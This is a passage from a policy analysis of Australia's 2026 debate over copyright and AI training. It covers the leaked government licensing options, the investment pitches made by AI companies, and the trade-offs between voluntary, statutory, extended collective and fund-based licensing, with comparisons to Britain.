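Rowland had ruled out free use but had not promised that companies would always need each owner's permission. SBS reported at the time that she regarded the work as unfinished and was sending it to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a panel of creative, media and technology organisations. Her department consulted the group between October and December and received 57 submissions. Treasury officials summarised three options in a brief for the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers (Treasury, 2026). One was to keep voluntary licensing, and the other two were forms of compulsory or collective licensing, under which developers could use works without asking individual owners as long as they paid.

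Within weeks of the refusal, the government was already considering paid use without individual permission, which bears on the later charge of a sudden reversal. Creators had some excuse for missing this, because a songwriter who hears that the government won't weaken copyright will reasonably assume that she can still say no to the use of her work.

In its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, the government kept every option open. It said it aimed to encourage innovation and protect creators, but it did not promise the disclosure or payment that the senators had recommended. It said it was still considering what the reference group had told it about licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum.

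Some ministers had gone further. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, had said in late March that the copyright laws were "not working" in the AI age. According to a newspaper article that Treasury attached to its brief, he indicated the government was looking at changes that would both attract investment and help rights holders pursue technology companies. Cabinet was reportedly split. The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) placed Charlton and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, on the side more open to the investment case, and Rowland and the arts minister, Tony Burke, on the more protective side.

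The dispute became public in June, when David Pocock alleged that cabinet was considering a copyright exception in return for data centres and a fund for the creative sector. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The ministers he named said his account was inaccurate. Musicians then travelled to Canberra to campaign against any exception, and the Prime Minister answered them two weeks later.

### The July promise and the September options

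In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, quoted in Jenke's *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that no company should build or train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control". He said artists must also control the price and value of their work, and he called anything less theft.

Music, publishing and news organisations welcomed the speech. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record labels' association ARIA, took it as a message to AI companies to "get on with licensing". Ormston said it meant companies must seek permission and pay. But Albanese had also promised that Australian law would spell out creators' ownership and control of their work. He said that no country had got this right yet, that artists did not have enough control over AI training anywhere, and that Australia should build its own solution. These remarks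 do not seem to defend the Copyright Act as it stands. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate ministers' work, while Rowland remained in charge of the copyright consultation, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026).

On 15 September, two months later, Pocock tabled screenshots in the Senate of a confidential consultation document titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the document's two options. In one, a company that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material whose owners had not protected it. In the other, deals with collecting societies and similar bodies would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members. Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would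 have to "digitally protect" their work.

The leak came during a week of lobbying. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, was reportedly meeting Australian officials. On 16 September, the ABC reported in a headline that top AI executives were meeting Albanese's ministers as the leak set off a political row.

Pocock told the Senate that the government was saying one thing in public and presenting something else in consultation. Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused the government of consulting in secret on how to appease big technology companies. The Digital Creators Coalition later compared the July speech with the new proposals and complained that the government had changed course with "no material change of fact".

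The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. The leaked document lists both among its key principles, along with certainty for everyone involved, "including AI companies".

This answer is at least arguable when it comes to control, because a creator who can opt out has some control. How much depends on whether opting out works. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' association that sent Albanese a joint letter with other rights holders on 19 October, thinks opting out would not work, because registries are burdensome and the usual technical signals to crawlers fail in practice. For example, a poet who puts such a signal on her own website can't add it to other sites that have copied her poem.

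Albanese's promise that artists would control the price is much harder to reconcile with the options. A photographer who never hears of the scheme would be included at a price someone else had negotiated, or perhaps for nothing. The government's best defence is that the options appear in a consultation document, not a bill, and ministers may still choose something closer to his speech.

### Support from both major parties

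The politics shifted again on 24 November, when the joint committee's report backed finding a new way to compensate artists whose work companies use to train AI. The news site Cedar News carried the headline *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The music industry still opposed any change.

This support matters because Labor does not have a majority in the Senate. The Greens and Pocock had both attacked the September options, so the government may well need Coalition votes to pass a copyright bill. But the agreement between the two parties is vague. In September, Cash wanted the government to enforce existing law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. A Coalition senator with that view could support a "new way" to compensate artists if it meant a cheap tribunal where artists could bring claims. The same senator could vote against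 a scheme with an opt-out without breaking a promise. Coalition members of a committee also do not commit their party to vote for a bill that has not been written.

### What the companies asked for

Two companies have explicitly linked training in Australia to copyright, and OpenAI did so in public. The day before the leak, Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reported O'Leary's interview with The Australian, in which she said that OpenAI could not build a training centre in Australia "if the copyright law is as it exists". She called copyright the "gating problem" and said the company would not discuss the energy needs of such a centre until the government had solved it. She gave no figure for the investment.

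Anthropic made its case in private, and most of what is known about it comes from papers that government departments released under freedom of information law. Charlton met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in India on 18 February. Before the meeting, officials at the industry department (DISR 2026) wanted Charlton to find out how Australian copyright affected the company's business and what alternatives it had explored outside the Copyright Act. On 4 March Anthropic asked ministers' advisers for a call about "model training", and three weeks later it asked to discuss copyright with the Attorney-General's officials, according to DISR emails.

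Amodei visited Canberra on 1 April, the day the government tabled its response to the Senate committee. Anthropic and the government also signed a memorandum of understanding, which Amodei said gave their collaboration "a formal foundation", Capital Brief reported. The memorandum covers safety, research, skills and energy, and officials did not list copyright among its areas. According to the Deccan Chronicle, Amodei had asked to see Chalmers about barriers to training, "particularly copyright reform", and officials told Chalmers to expect him to say that investment was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

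According to The Lawyer Mag's report on the brief, Anthropic wanted certainty about what it would owe, and especially about the "long tail" of small rights holders whom a developer can't easily identify or license one by one. It did not ask for an outright exemption. Treasury officials noted that Anthropic had made no submission on copyright to the Attorney-General's Department. The department had consulted only a selected group, which did not include Anthropic.

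The sums in the debate vary widely, and not all of them depend on copyright:

| Sum | What it would pay for | Link to copyright | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) | Anthropic's proposed AI infrastructure | Anthropic wants clarity first | The Lawyer Mag |
| At least A$50 billion | Data centres, under the deal Pocock alleged | In return for a carve-out; ministers deny it | The Lawyer Mag |
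| About A$350 million a year | A creative-sector fund in the same alleged deal | In return for a carve-out; ministers deny it | The Lawyer Mag |
| A$32 billion | A planned Queensland data centre hub; Anthropic is leasing part | None for running models, but Anthropic is not expected to train there under present law | Information Age |
| A$7 billion | A NextDC data centre with OpenAI as first major customer | Agreed in 2025 under present law | Information Age |

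These figures should not be added together, because Anthropic's US$15 billion may include its Queensland lease and Pocock's A$50 billion may include both. The alleged fund would have been worth 0.7 per cent of the alleged investment each year. Pocock's account of the fund has some outside support, because So's July article described AI companies pitching a fund for creatives.

### The case for legal certainty

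Developers train overseas and most Australian creators get nothing, which creators complain about and the companies also point out. The companies argue that a developer wanting to train in Sydney could negotiate with a record label or a newspaper group, but could not find the owners of millions of blog posts, photographs and out-of-print books, and any owner it missed could sue.

If the law let an AI company use copyrighted material without permission for a known payment, the company could move some of its training to Australia, where Parliament could make it pay. A blogger whom no AI company would have approached for a licence might then get a little money. News organisations and record labels would gain much less, because they can negotiate for themselves and would lose bargaining power if they could no longer refuse to license their work.

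Ormston disputes that the law is an obstacle. In a summary of its submission to the joint committee, his organisation, APRA AMCOS, said no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," he said in response to O'Leary. In March, Treasury officials similarly advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating with large rights holders under the present law. Neither response addresses the many small rights holders. But a developer that has not approached the country's largest music licensing body has a weak case for arguing that licensing has failed.

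### Whether copyright decides where companies train

The argument also depends on the training coming to Australia, and there is little evidence that it would. Large data centres are needed both to train models and to run them for customers. Running a finished model raises few copyright problems in Australia, and companies have their own reasons to do it locally. When Anthropic announced its Sydney office in March, it said that Australian businesses and government agencies often asked for local capacity, particularly those that must keep their data in the country.

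Companies have kept investing in data centres of this kind without any change in the law. The Australian Government reports that Australia attracted US$6.7 billion of data centre investment in 2024, the second highest total in the world. According to the March 2026 press article attached to Treasury's brief, copyright was a hurdle to Anthropic running its models in Australia as well as training them. The company had still signed the Queensland lease by mid-September. So a threat that data centres in general will go elsewhere deserves little weight.

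Training is different, and O'Leary's refusal is probably sincere, because no sensible general counsel would approve a training run that almost certainly infringed copyright. But she described copyright as only the first obstacle. Changing the law would get OpenAI to start talking about energy without committing the company to build anything.

The other obstacles are large. Training can take place far from a model's users, so a developer can search the world for the cheapest and quickest site.

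In theory, Australia's electricity and land give it an advantage. According to the industry department's brief for the April meeting, the prospect of cost-effective renewable energy drew Anthropic to the country, and the government advertises its available land and political stability. But developers often complained to Treasury about slow environmental and planning approvals, which state and local governments partly control. The Queensland hub was still waiting for council approval in September. The government also expects data centre developers to fund their own renewable power.

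Chips are the largest cost of a big training centre. Australia makes none of the advanced ones, and they cost about the same wherever a company installs them, so they give Australia no advantage. Tax probably puts the country at a disadvantage. Large companies pay 30 per cent tax on profits in Australia, compared with a federal rate of 21 per cent in the United States, where a 2025 law also lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. For a company spending billions of dollars on chips, that deduction alone could matter more than a licensing bill of a few hundred million.

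The United States also suggests that companies will invest without legal certainty. Amodei has said publicly that fair use covers training, but Treasury officials told Chalmers that the question was unsettled and counted 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright by February 2026. Anthropic had by then agreed to the *Bartz* settlement, but it kept building in the United States, the only country where it was building its own data centres, according to DISR's April brief.

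Australian law is arguably the more certain of the two, since a company that trains in Sydney on unlicensed novels can be fairly sure that it is infringing. The companies' problem in Australia is that they are unlikely to win in court. When they ask for "certainty", they mean a smaller liability with a limit they know in advance.

Most of the public evidence that a new law would bring AI training to Australia comes from the AI companies themselves. In March the industry was privately warning that the opportunity for investment could end within 18 months, or around September 2027. Nobody outside the companies can check that date, and they lose nothing by giving such a warning. The British government faced similar arguments, but on 18 March it dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out, noted the lack of evidence about copyright's effect on AI, and said it would not change the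 law until it was confident that reform would work.

Creators risk giving up the power to refuse while the training stays in Texas. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories described this in their letter as accepting "permanently weaker protections in exchange for speculative AI investments". The government could reduce the risk by protecting a company from lawsuits only after it had spent an agreed amount on training in Australia. That would be close to the deal that Pocock alleged in June and ministers denied they were making.

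## Voluntary licensing under the present law

The Copyright Act already lets AI companies train on Australian work if they first buy a voluntary licence, a permission that the rights holder can grant, price or refuse. Senator David Pocock and the main music organisations want the government to leave the Act unchanged and get the companies to buy these licences. Whether that would work depends on how practical the deals are and on why AI companies have made so few of them in Australia.

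### What an AI licence contains

Suppose a Melbourne publisher offers an AI developer 500 history books. The contract lists the books, and the publisher promises that it owns the rights it is selling. That promise can be hard to make for older books. A contract from 1995 may have given the publisher little more than the right to print a book, so the author would still hold the right to license it for AI training. The rights to the book's photographs may belong to other people.

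The contract then sets out whether the developer may use the work for training, retrieval or both. Training changes the model. Retrieval does not change it; the system answers a user's question by looking up relevant pages in a stored copy and writing from them. Other terms limit output, for instance by capping how many consecutive words the system may reproduce. The publisher can license one use and keep the others. A newspaper may care most about retrieval, because users want today's news, while a back catalogue of history books is mainly useful for training.

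A licence usually runs for a few years. The price may be a lump sum, a fee for each title or each retrieval, or a share of revenue. The publisher also needs a way to check that the developer keeps to the deal. The publisher cannot tell from the finished model whether the developer used 500 books or 600, so a careful publisher insists that the developer keep records of its datasets and open them to an independent auditor. Retrieval is easier to audit, since the system can log every lookup.

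The end of the licence causes the most trouble, because a developer cannot simply take a book back out of a trained model. It can delete the stored files, but training has already changed the model's numbers, and the only sure way to remove the book's influence is to train again without it. The contract may let the developer keep using every model it trained during the term and forbid only new training, or it may require the developer to retire those models by a set date. If the contract doesn't cover this, the publisher may have no copyright claim against a model that holds no substantial part of any book.

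A three-year licence that lets the developer keep the model afterwards is close to a sale. A newspaper can accept this because the developer will want next year's articles too. A publisher of old history books has nothing new to withhold after the third year, so it should ask for most of its money at the start.

### One licence for many works

A collecting society can spare a developer thousands of these negotiations by offering its members' works under one contract. It can license only the rights its members have given it, so it may need their permission before it licenses training. Even with a collecting society, a developer that trains on music recordings needs at least two licences, because it copies both the song and the recording. APRA AMCOS licenses songs, while record labels usually own the recordings.

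The Copyright Agency recently signed a collective licence that lets Commonwealth Bank's workplace AI tools use news articles, research papers and book extracts, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). The fees go to creators and publishers. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, called it "a practical step", and it shows that one contract can cover many owners. But the customer is a bank whose staff want to consult documents, which sounds more like retrieval than training. The price and length of the deal are not public.

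STIM, the Swedish music society, launched a collective licence for AI training in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up much smaller than OpenAI.

Under section 157 of the Copyright Act, someone who thinks a collecting society has unreasonably refused a licence, or asked too much for one, can apply to the Copyright Tribunal. The wording seems broad enough to cover a licence to copy songs for AI training, though Parliament did not have AI in mind when it wrote the section. A developer that wanted Australian songs could therefore ask APRA AMCOS for terms and, if it objected to them, ask the Tribunal for better ones. It has no such option against a novelist or a record label that licenses its own work.

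### What companies have bought so far

Overseas, AI companies have signed many licences, mostly with large media businesses. The contracts are private, but some of the terms have come out:

| Deal | Works and uses | Term | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | Current and archived news, for answering users and improving OpenAI's products | Five years | More than US$250 million, partly in credits |
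| Microsoft and HarperCollins, November 2024 | Selected older non-fiction, for training, if the author agreed | Three years | US$5,000 a title, half to the author |
| Amazon and The New York Times, May 2025 | News, recipes and sport, for training and for excerpts in Amazon's products | Several years | US$20–25 million a year |
| Suno and Warner Music, November 2025 | Music, for new licensed music generators | Not published | Not published |

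The Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp and Amazon prices, and an author who received the HarperCollins offer posted its terms online. Warner's deal with Suno settled a lawsuit, and Suno said it would retire its existing models once the licensed ones were ready.

The News Corp deal matters in Australia because it covers The Australian, the Herald Sun, The Daily Telegraph and several of the company's other Australian papers. This is hard to reconcile with APRA AMCOS's claim that no major AI platform had sought a licence in Australia in four years. In its September response to OpenAI, the society had described its own experience: "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay". APRA AMCOS would know whether it had been contacted itself, but the wider claim holds only if "in Australia" refers to where the negotiation took place, since News Corp is an American company based in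 New York.

AI companies pay for some Australian work when a global business owns it. They have paid the Herald Sun's owner, for example, but Australian songwriters who rely on APRA AMCOS have seen no equivalent deal.

Creators' organisations say voluntary AI licensing is a young market that the government should not disturb. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories called it "fast-developing" and feared that the September proposals would destroy it. The Digital Creators Coalition told the Prime Minister that there was no market failure to justify intervention. Its letter quoted Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, which had cited the US Copyright Office. The Office had found that a market for training data was developing and advised letting it mature. But it was looking at American licensing, so its finding is weak evidence that Australian poets will be able to sell licences.

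### The companies' explanation

AI companies told the committee that they could not feasibly strike separate agreements with so many rights holders. The ABC, the national broadcaster, called this a fallacy. In its submission, which The Queenslander reported, it said that it handled a high volume of copyright material and contracts on a far smaller budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ABC clears rights for programmes that it makes or buys and so generally knows whom to contact, whereas a crawler may collect a page from an abandoned forum that doesn't give the author's real name. The ABC's own archive, however, has one obvious owner that AI companies can easily contact.

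In their submissions, the companies asked Parliament for permission to train on creators' work. Anthropic proposed "a narrow form of conditional approval" and said it was open to conditions such as investment that would support Australian creators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026). OpenAI wanted a framework that "allows models to learn from publicly available information" and gives rights holders opportunities to collaborate. Much of what creators hope to license is publicly available, including free news articles and lyrics on a band's website. If companies could train on all of it without asking, they would have little reason to pay for anything except material behind a paywall and the right to display long extracts.

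Neither proposal explains why no AI companies contacted APRA AMCOS. The most likely reason is that the companies train abroad, where an Australian licence gives them little protection that they need. Buying one might even weaken a fair use defence in the United States. Fair use depends partly on harm to the work's market, and a developer that buys training licences in Australia helps American plaintiffs show that such a market exists. Companies have signed American deals despite this risk, but mainly with rights holders who could afford to sue or had new material to sell every day.

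### The case for leaving the Act alone

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is the most useful support for this position because the commissioners first considered an exception for AI training. They then backed licensing as the main way to access creative works and found it "premature to make changes to Australia's copyright laws", as IT Brief New Zealand reported.

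Pocock's dissenting report goes further. According to CPA's account, Pocock asked the government to leave copyright law unchanged, concentrate on enforcing it, and help rights holders and AI companies reach licensing deals. He thought companies that had worked out how to charge for their products could find a way to pay the people whose work they had taken. He wanted any future change to wait for full public consultation, modelling of its effects on copyright around the world, and the consent of a majority of rights holders.

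The last condition would be close to a permanent veto. Nearly every adult who has taken a photograph is a rights holder, and without a register nobody could count a majority. In practice the government would have to ask industry organisations, which would give record labels and publishers more influence than the amateurs who outnumber them.

His call for the government to help with licensing deals is more practical. Without amending the Copyright Act, the government could publish model contracts, pay for a database of who owns what, or buy AI services only from companies that license their training data. A customer as large as the government might persuade a developer to start negotiating. A database would cost little compared with the investment ministers are trying to attract.

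In its reply to the final report, APRA AMCOS said a licence would give AI companies the certainty they want. A licence would do so only for the works it covers. A company with a licence for a million songs knows exactly what it may copy and what it owes, but it has no more certainty about the millions of works outside the deal, which are the ones Anthropic worries about. APRA AMCOS has also been preparing for a market that does not yet exist in Australia. In October it backed a set of AI licensing principles from IMPF and IMPEL, two organisations of independent music publishers.

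Screen producers have similar aims, which their industry body, Screen Producers Australia, set out in C21Media's *SPA calls for ‘consent, compensation, transparency’ in Australia’s approach to AI*. A voluntary licence provides consent and compensation, but present copyright law does not make developers publish what they trained on. Meeting all three demands would therefore require at least one new legal duty, even if the rest of the Act stayed the same.

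Paul Dempsey, the singer of the rock band Something for Kate, said the existing rules worked well and that artists negotiated payment for their work "every day of the week". He thought that if Australia weakened those rules, companies could bring creative work from all over the world to be processed there, and the country would become a "laundering haven". His interviewer, Ebony Bennett of the Australia Institute, compared this to a tax haven, which gave The Point's *'A tax haven for cultural content'* its title. Pocock made the same comparison, saying that "Australia must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands."

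The comparison with a tax haven has some merit, because an Australian exception would normally apply to foreign works too. A company could copy a British novel in Sydney without asking its British owner. But this would be useful only if other countries accepted the resulting models. The Digital Creators Coalition predicts that the United States and the European Union would keep out models trained in Australia on unlicensed work, in which case few companies would come. However, the English ruling against Getty suggests that a model may be able to move freely between countries if it contains no copies of the works it was trained on, which would make Dempsey's fear reasonable.

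In November the Australian Financial Review reported that the government was considering exempting music from any change. Musicians would have kept voluntary licensing while authors and photographers lost it. The music industry refused, and Pocock called the idea a "divide and conquer strategy". The refusal is to the musicians' credit, since the deal would have given them most of what they were asking for.

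### Owners nobody can reach

The companies' complaint about the number of owners has some merit. Suppose a dataset draws on works from ten million owners, and finding each one and agreeing on terms costs A$100 in labour. The developer would spend A$1 billion before paying for any works, many of which would be worth a few cents each. No collecting society covers most of these owners, because people who write product reviews or answer questions on forums have never needed one.

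A defender of the present law can reply that the developer should leave out whatever it can't license, as film-makers often do when a song is too expensive. But a model trained only on licensed, out-of-copyright and freely offered material might be somewhat worse, and it would have to compete with models from American companies that didn't exclude unlicensed material. Voluntary licensing can probably supply books, music and journalism, but is much less likely to supply the whole web.

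Some works cannot be licensed because their owners cannot be identified or found. Lawyers call these orphan works, and examples include a photograph with no name on it or a novel whose author died without clear heirs. The government's Copyright Amendment Bill 2025 contained a scheme to limit the liability of people who use an orphan work after a reasonably diligent search for the owner. The scheme suits a museum with a box of wartime photographs, but a developer would have to search separately for the owner of each of several million works, which again raises the problem of cost.

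### Small creators and old training

Creators who can be found may still get a poor deal. A developer loses little if one poet refuses, and it knows that the poet can't afford to sue. In early 2025 the Melbourne publisher Black Inc. asked its authors to let it license their books for AI training in return for half of the net receipts. Guardian Australia reported that some were unhappy, partly because they had only days to decide. The authors could refuse, which the September proposals would make harder, but they had no part in any talks with a developer and couldn't judge the price.

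Bargaining together helps creators. Collecting societies do this for their members, and since 2021 the competition regulator has allowed businesses with a turnover under A$10 million to negotiate as a group without breaking competition law. Freelance illustrators could already use this rule, but AI companies are not obliged to respond to them.

The hardest problem for Pocock's position is that so much training has already happened in other countries. Dempsey found that a company had scraped his band's entire catalogue in the United States. He cited this as a reason to protect the present law, but Australian law had not protected the songs and gives him no obvious claim over copying in America. Neither stricter enforcement of the Act nor a payment scheme limited to training in Australia would change that. As long as training stays abroad, the price of licensing an Australian song depends largely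 on American judges, and the Third Circuit's September ruling may have strengthened Australian creators' bargaining power more than anything Parliament has done.

### Britain's licensing-first approach

Britain has had the same debate, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee firmly supported licensing in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), published on 6 March. The committee found that copyright law was not out of date. It blamed widespread unlicensed copying, and developers' secrecy about it, for leaving rights holders unable to enforce their rights. It wanted the government to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out, require developers by law to disclose their training data, and support a licensing market that worked for small rights holders and small AI firms as well as large ones.

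The peers thought it unwise to sacrifice creative industries for speculative gains from AI. Those industries added £124 billion to the British economy in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, while the AI sector added £11.8 billion and employed about 86,000 in 2024. This comparison understates the possible gains from AI, because the British government expects the largest ones to come from its use in other sectors. The committee's stronger argument was that there was little evidence that weaker copyright would make the AI sector grow much.

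It also found that mixed messages from ministers and a long consultation had stalled licensing. The same may now be happening in Australia. A company that thinks Parliament might soon let it train for a low standard fee has good reason to put off paying a record label's price. That can't explain all four years of silence, since the government wasn't publicly considering such a scheme for most of that time, but it makes a rush of licences in early 2027 unlikely.

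The peers and Pocock agree about keeping the right to refuse, but the peers put much more weight on disclosure. They also wanted the government to look for ways to ensure the money reached individual creators, possibly through collecting societies. Pocock calls for action to "facilitate" deals but leaves open both disclosure and how the money would reach individual creators.

The British government accepted only part of this. Baroness Keeley, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said in the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) that the government had stood by its March decision on the opt-out. The government offered to develop "best practice" on disclosure, but Keeley said this would neither promote licensing nor allow proper enforcement. She also urged ministers to rule out a separate exception for commercial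 research.

By October, the British government had still not said what regulatory action it would take. On the 13th, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked what the government was doing for the "emerging" collective licensing market, including smaller and independent creators. Britain had kept the right to refuse, as Pocock wants Australia to do, but seven months after the Lords report its small creators were still waiting for a market in which to use it.

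## Licences and safe harbours created by law

No developer can sign a voluntary licence with every copyright owner, and the owners it misses can still sue. Parliament could remove that risk in two ways. It could license developers to use the works in return for payment, or it could create a safe harbour that stops owners from suing a developer if it meets a condition, such as paying into a fund. The two options are much the same for the developer but can be very different for a songwriter, because a licence fee depends on the use of her songs, while the condition for a safe harbour may be unrelated to her or her songs.

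Published accounts disagree about which designs the government is considering. The document leaked in September contained a quota of deals and a scheme run through collecting societies. Two months later, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) described a quota and a central fund for creators. The government may have changed its options, or the "fund" may be a loose description of the collecting societies, since companies would pay a central body in both cases. Unlike a fund, however, a collecting society can turn down a poor offer.

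The table covers these designs, the statutory licence from an earlier consultation, and Copyright Plus, a proposal from researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

| Design | Who may use which works | Can a creator refuse? | Who pays whom | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Any developer that promises to pay; all works in a category | No | Developer pays a collecting society, which pays owners | Creators who object to training |
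| Extended collective licence | Developers that sign with an authorised society; works by members and non-members | Yes, by opting out | Developer pays the society, which pays owners | Fields with no representative society |
| Fund (Good Ancestors' version) | Permit holders training in Australia; works not behind a digital lock | Australian owners only, by opting out | Developer pays the government, which pays creators separately | Most foreign owners |
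| Quota of deals | Developers with enough deals; any unprotected Australian material | Only by "digitally protecting" the work | Developer pays the owners it signs | Owners without a deal |
| Copyright Plus | Developers with the owner's licence | Owners can; artists would get stronger protection | Developer pays the owner | Under copyright alone, artists who signed away their rights |

### The statutory licence and the schools that use one

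Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) explains that a single fee would cover all the material in a category under the statutory licence in the government's October 2025 consultation paper. Owners would not be able to opt out of the licence.

Australian schools and universities already copy under a licence of this kind. A teacher who finds a poem online can copy it for her class without finding the poet, reading the website's terms or checking whether it is a pirate site, according to Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025). She may also copy material from behind a digital lock. The body that runs her school has sent the agency a remuneration notice, a written promise to pay "equitable remuneration". It can send the notice before the amount is known. The two sides then negotiate the amount, and the Copyright Tribunal sets it if they can't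 agree. The agency collects the money and passes it on to copyright owners.

Under the licence, copying must be for education and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner, meaning it must not cause harm that money can't put right. The agency gives the example of using Indigenous cultural material without following the protocols that First Nations people have established. The licence doesn't cover software or films that haven't been broadcast.

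Much of this would suit an AI developer, which worries creators. Under the same rules, a company could send a notice, train a model and sell it before the Tribunal had set a fee. By then, copyright owners could not withhold their work. A school that copies first and pays later does little damage because it isn't building a product that competes with the writers it copies.

The Copyright Act contains statutory licences for businesses. Radio stations can broadcast sound recordings under section 109, and record companies can make new versions of recorded songs under section 55. Copyright Agency notes that commercial agreements now cover most of these uses, though the parties negotiate knowing what the law will impose if they can't agree. Section 183 gives governments a broader licence. Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) suggests that a state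 education department could already use this licence to build an AI tutor.

Screenrights, a collecting society for film and television, runs several statutory licences but opposes one for commercial AI training. In a survey of its members, 35.8 per cent of respondents said they would not license their work to AI developers, and a statutory licence would override their refusal. Neither Copyright Agency nor the technology industry's association, AIIA (2025), saw a need for the licence. AIIA preferred voluntary deals and feared that both collective schemes would deter investment. Developers also worried about paying for material that competitors abroad might use for free. The best argument for the licence is that no other design here promises payment for every work in a category, including works whose owners could never get a response from a company.

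### Extended collective licensing

The Nordic countries introduced extended collective licensing in the early 1960s so that broadcasters could play music without getting permission for each song. The society that signs the contract must represent a substantial share of the copyright owners in its field and treat non-members as it treats its members. Non-members can opt out of most of these schemes.

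The National Library of Norway has used the method to put about 250,000 books online. It signed a contract with Kopinor, a collecting society for authors and publishers, and the law extended the contract to authors whom Kopinor did not represent. Anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read the books, and the library pays Kopinor by the page. An author who objects can have a book taken down, but authors and publishers have withdrawn only a few thousand.

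Screenrights wants a similar system for AI in Australia and has worked out the steps. Take a developer that wants to train a speech model on documentaries:

1. Screenrights would show that it represents many of the owners of such films, and would get the informed consent of a substantial proportion of the members concerned.
2. It would apply to a regulator, probably the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), for authority to license documentaries for this one use.
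3. It would advertise the proposed licence, and any owner could withdraw everything or only particular films.
4. It would negotiate the price and conditions with the developer, which could include limits on what the model may produce.
5. It would collect the fee and share it among members and non-members on equal terms. Owners who had not opted out could no longer sue over uses that the licence allowed.

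The developer could not start until it and the society had agreed on every term. This is the main difference from the schools' licence, and it gives the society bargaining power because the society can refuse a deal.

The survey also supports the claim that small producers need help. Of the respondents, 64.2 per cent were willing to license AI developers or at least not opposed, but 82.3 per cent of that group could not do it alone or were unsure whether they could. So just over half of all respondents were open to licensing but doubted they could manage it alone, and only about one in nine was both open and confident. Screenrights has an interest in this result because it would run the scheme.

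Copyright Agency, which licenses text and images, disagreed. It thought extended licensing would add too few works to its voluntary licences to justify the cost. Both may be right about their own fields. A novel usually has one or two owners, while rights in a film are often split among many people, and Screenrights finds that a voluntary scheme can stall because some of them never reply.

Extended licensing does much less to address the companies' complaint about millions of small owners, because it works only where a collecting society already represents a good share of the owners in a field. Britain, whose law Screenrights takes as its model, has had the rules since 2014. The Copyright Licensing Agency applied for authority to use them but withdrew its application in 2018.

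The government's collecting-society option may be a looser version of extended licensing. Information Age's account of the leak mentions deals that would bind non-members in the same industry, but doesn't mention consent from members or a regulator. News/Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories called the option a "vague form" of extended licensing. They cited a Kluwer Copyright Blog post of 24 September by Rita Matulionyte, a copyright scholar at Macquarie University, whose title was a question about what the legislation would look like. In June, Matulionyte had lectured on compulsory and extended licensing at Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. According to the institute's announcement (IViR, 2026), the lecture would cover how national circumstances affect which model suits a country.

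### Paying into a fund

AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that in July Anthropic was offering a pool of money for content if it could make overall deals with owners through a simple system. The most detailed public plan of this type comes from Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, whose chief executive described it in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026).

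A company training AI in Australia would buy a permit from the government, and copyright would then not restrict that training. The permit would not allow the company to break through paywalls or other digital locks, so publishers could still sell access to the material behind them. Australian rights holders could opt out. The fee would go into consolidated revenue, the government's general account. A separate fund would support creators, modelled on the Public Lending Right scheme, which compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending.

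Keeping the permit and the fund separate means nobody has to work out what is in a dataset before paying anyone. It also means a creator's payment would depend on the government of the day, because a treasurer looking for savings could cut the fund and keep the permit fees.

Good Ancestors calls the permit "the opposite" of a text and data mining exception because companies would have to pay for it. That is true for the government's budget, but for an Irish novelist whose book is in the dataset, the permit is very close to an exception. The company uses her book without asking her, she has no promised right to opt out, and a fund for Australian creators would not pay her.

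### A set number of deals

Neither published account of the quota says how many deals a company would need before it could train on everyone else's unprotected work.

Suppose a company must sign deals with 30 rights owners before it may use other owners' unprotected work. The first 30 can bargain hard because the company needs all of them, and the thirtieth may be able to hold out for a very good price. The company then has no need to pay the thirty-first, since it may already use her unprotected work. A sensible company would sign the owners of the largest catalogues and stop at 30. It might also try to fill the quota with token deals for a few dollars, unless the law set a minimum value or required the deals to cover a certain share of each industry.

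The quota's advantages are that willing parties would negotiate those 30 prices and that the companies would finally have a reason to negotiate with Australian owners. But the benefit would go mainly to businesses that can already get a meeting with them. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories objected that everyone outside "the lucky few" would have to opt out or lose their rights.

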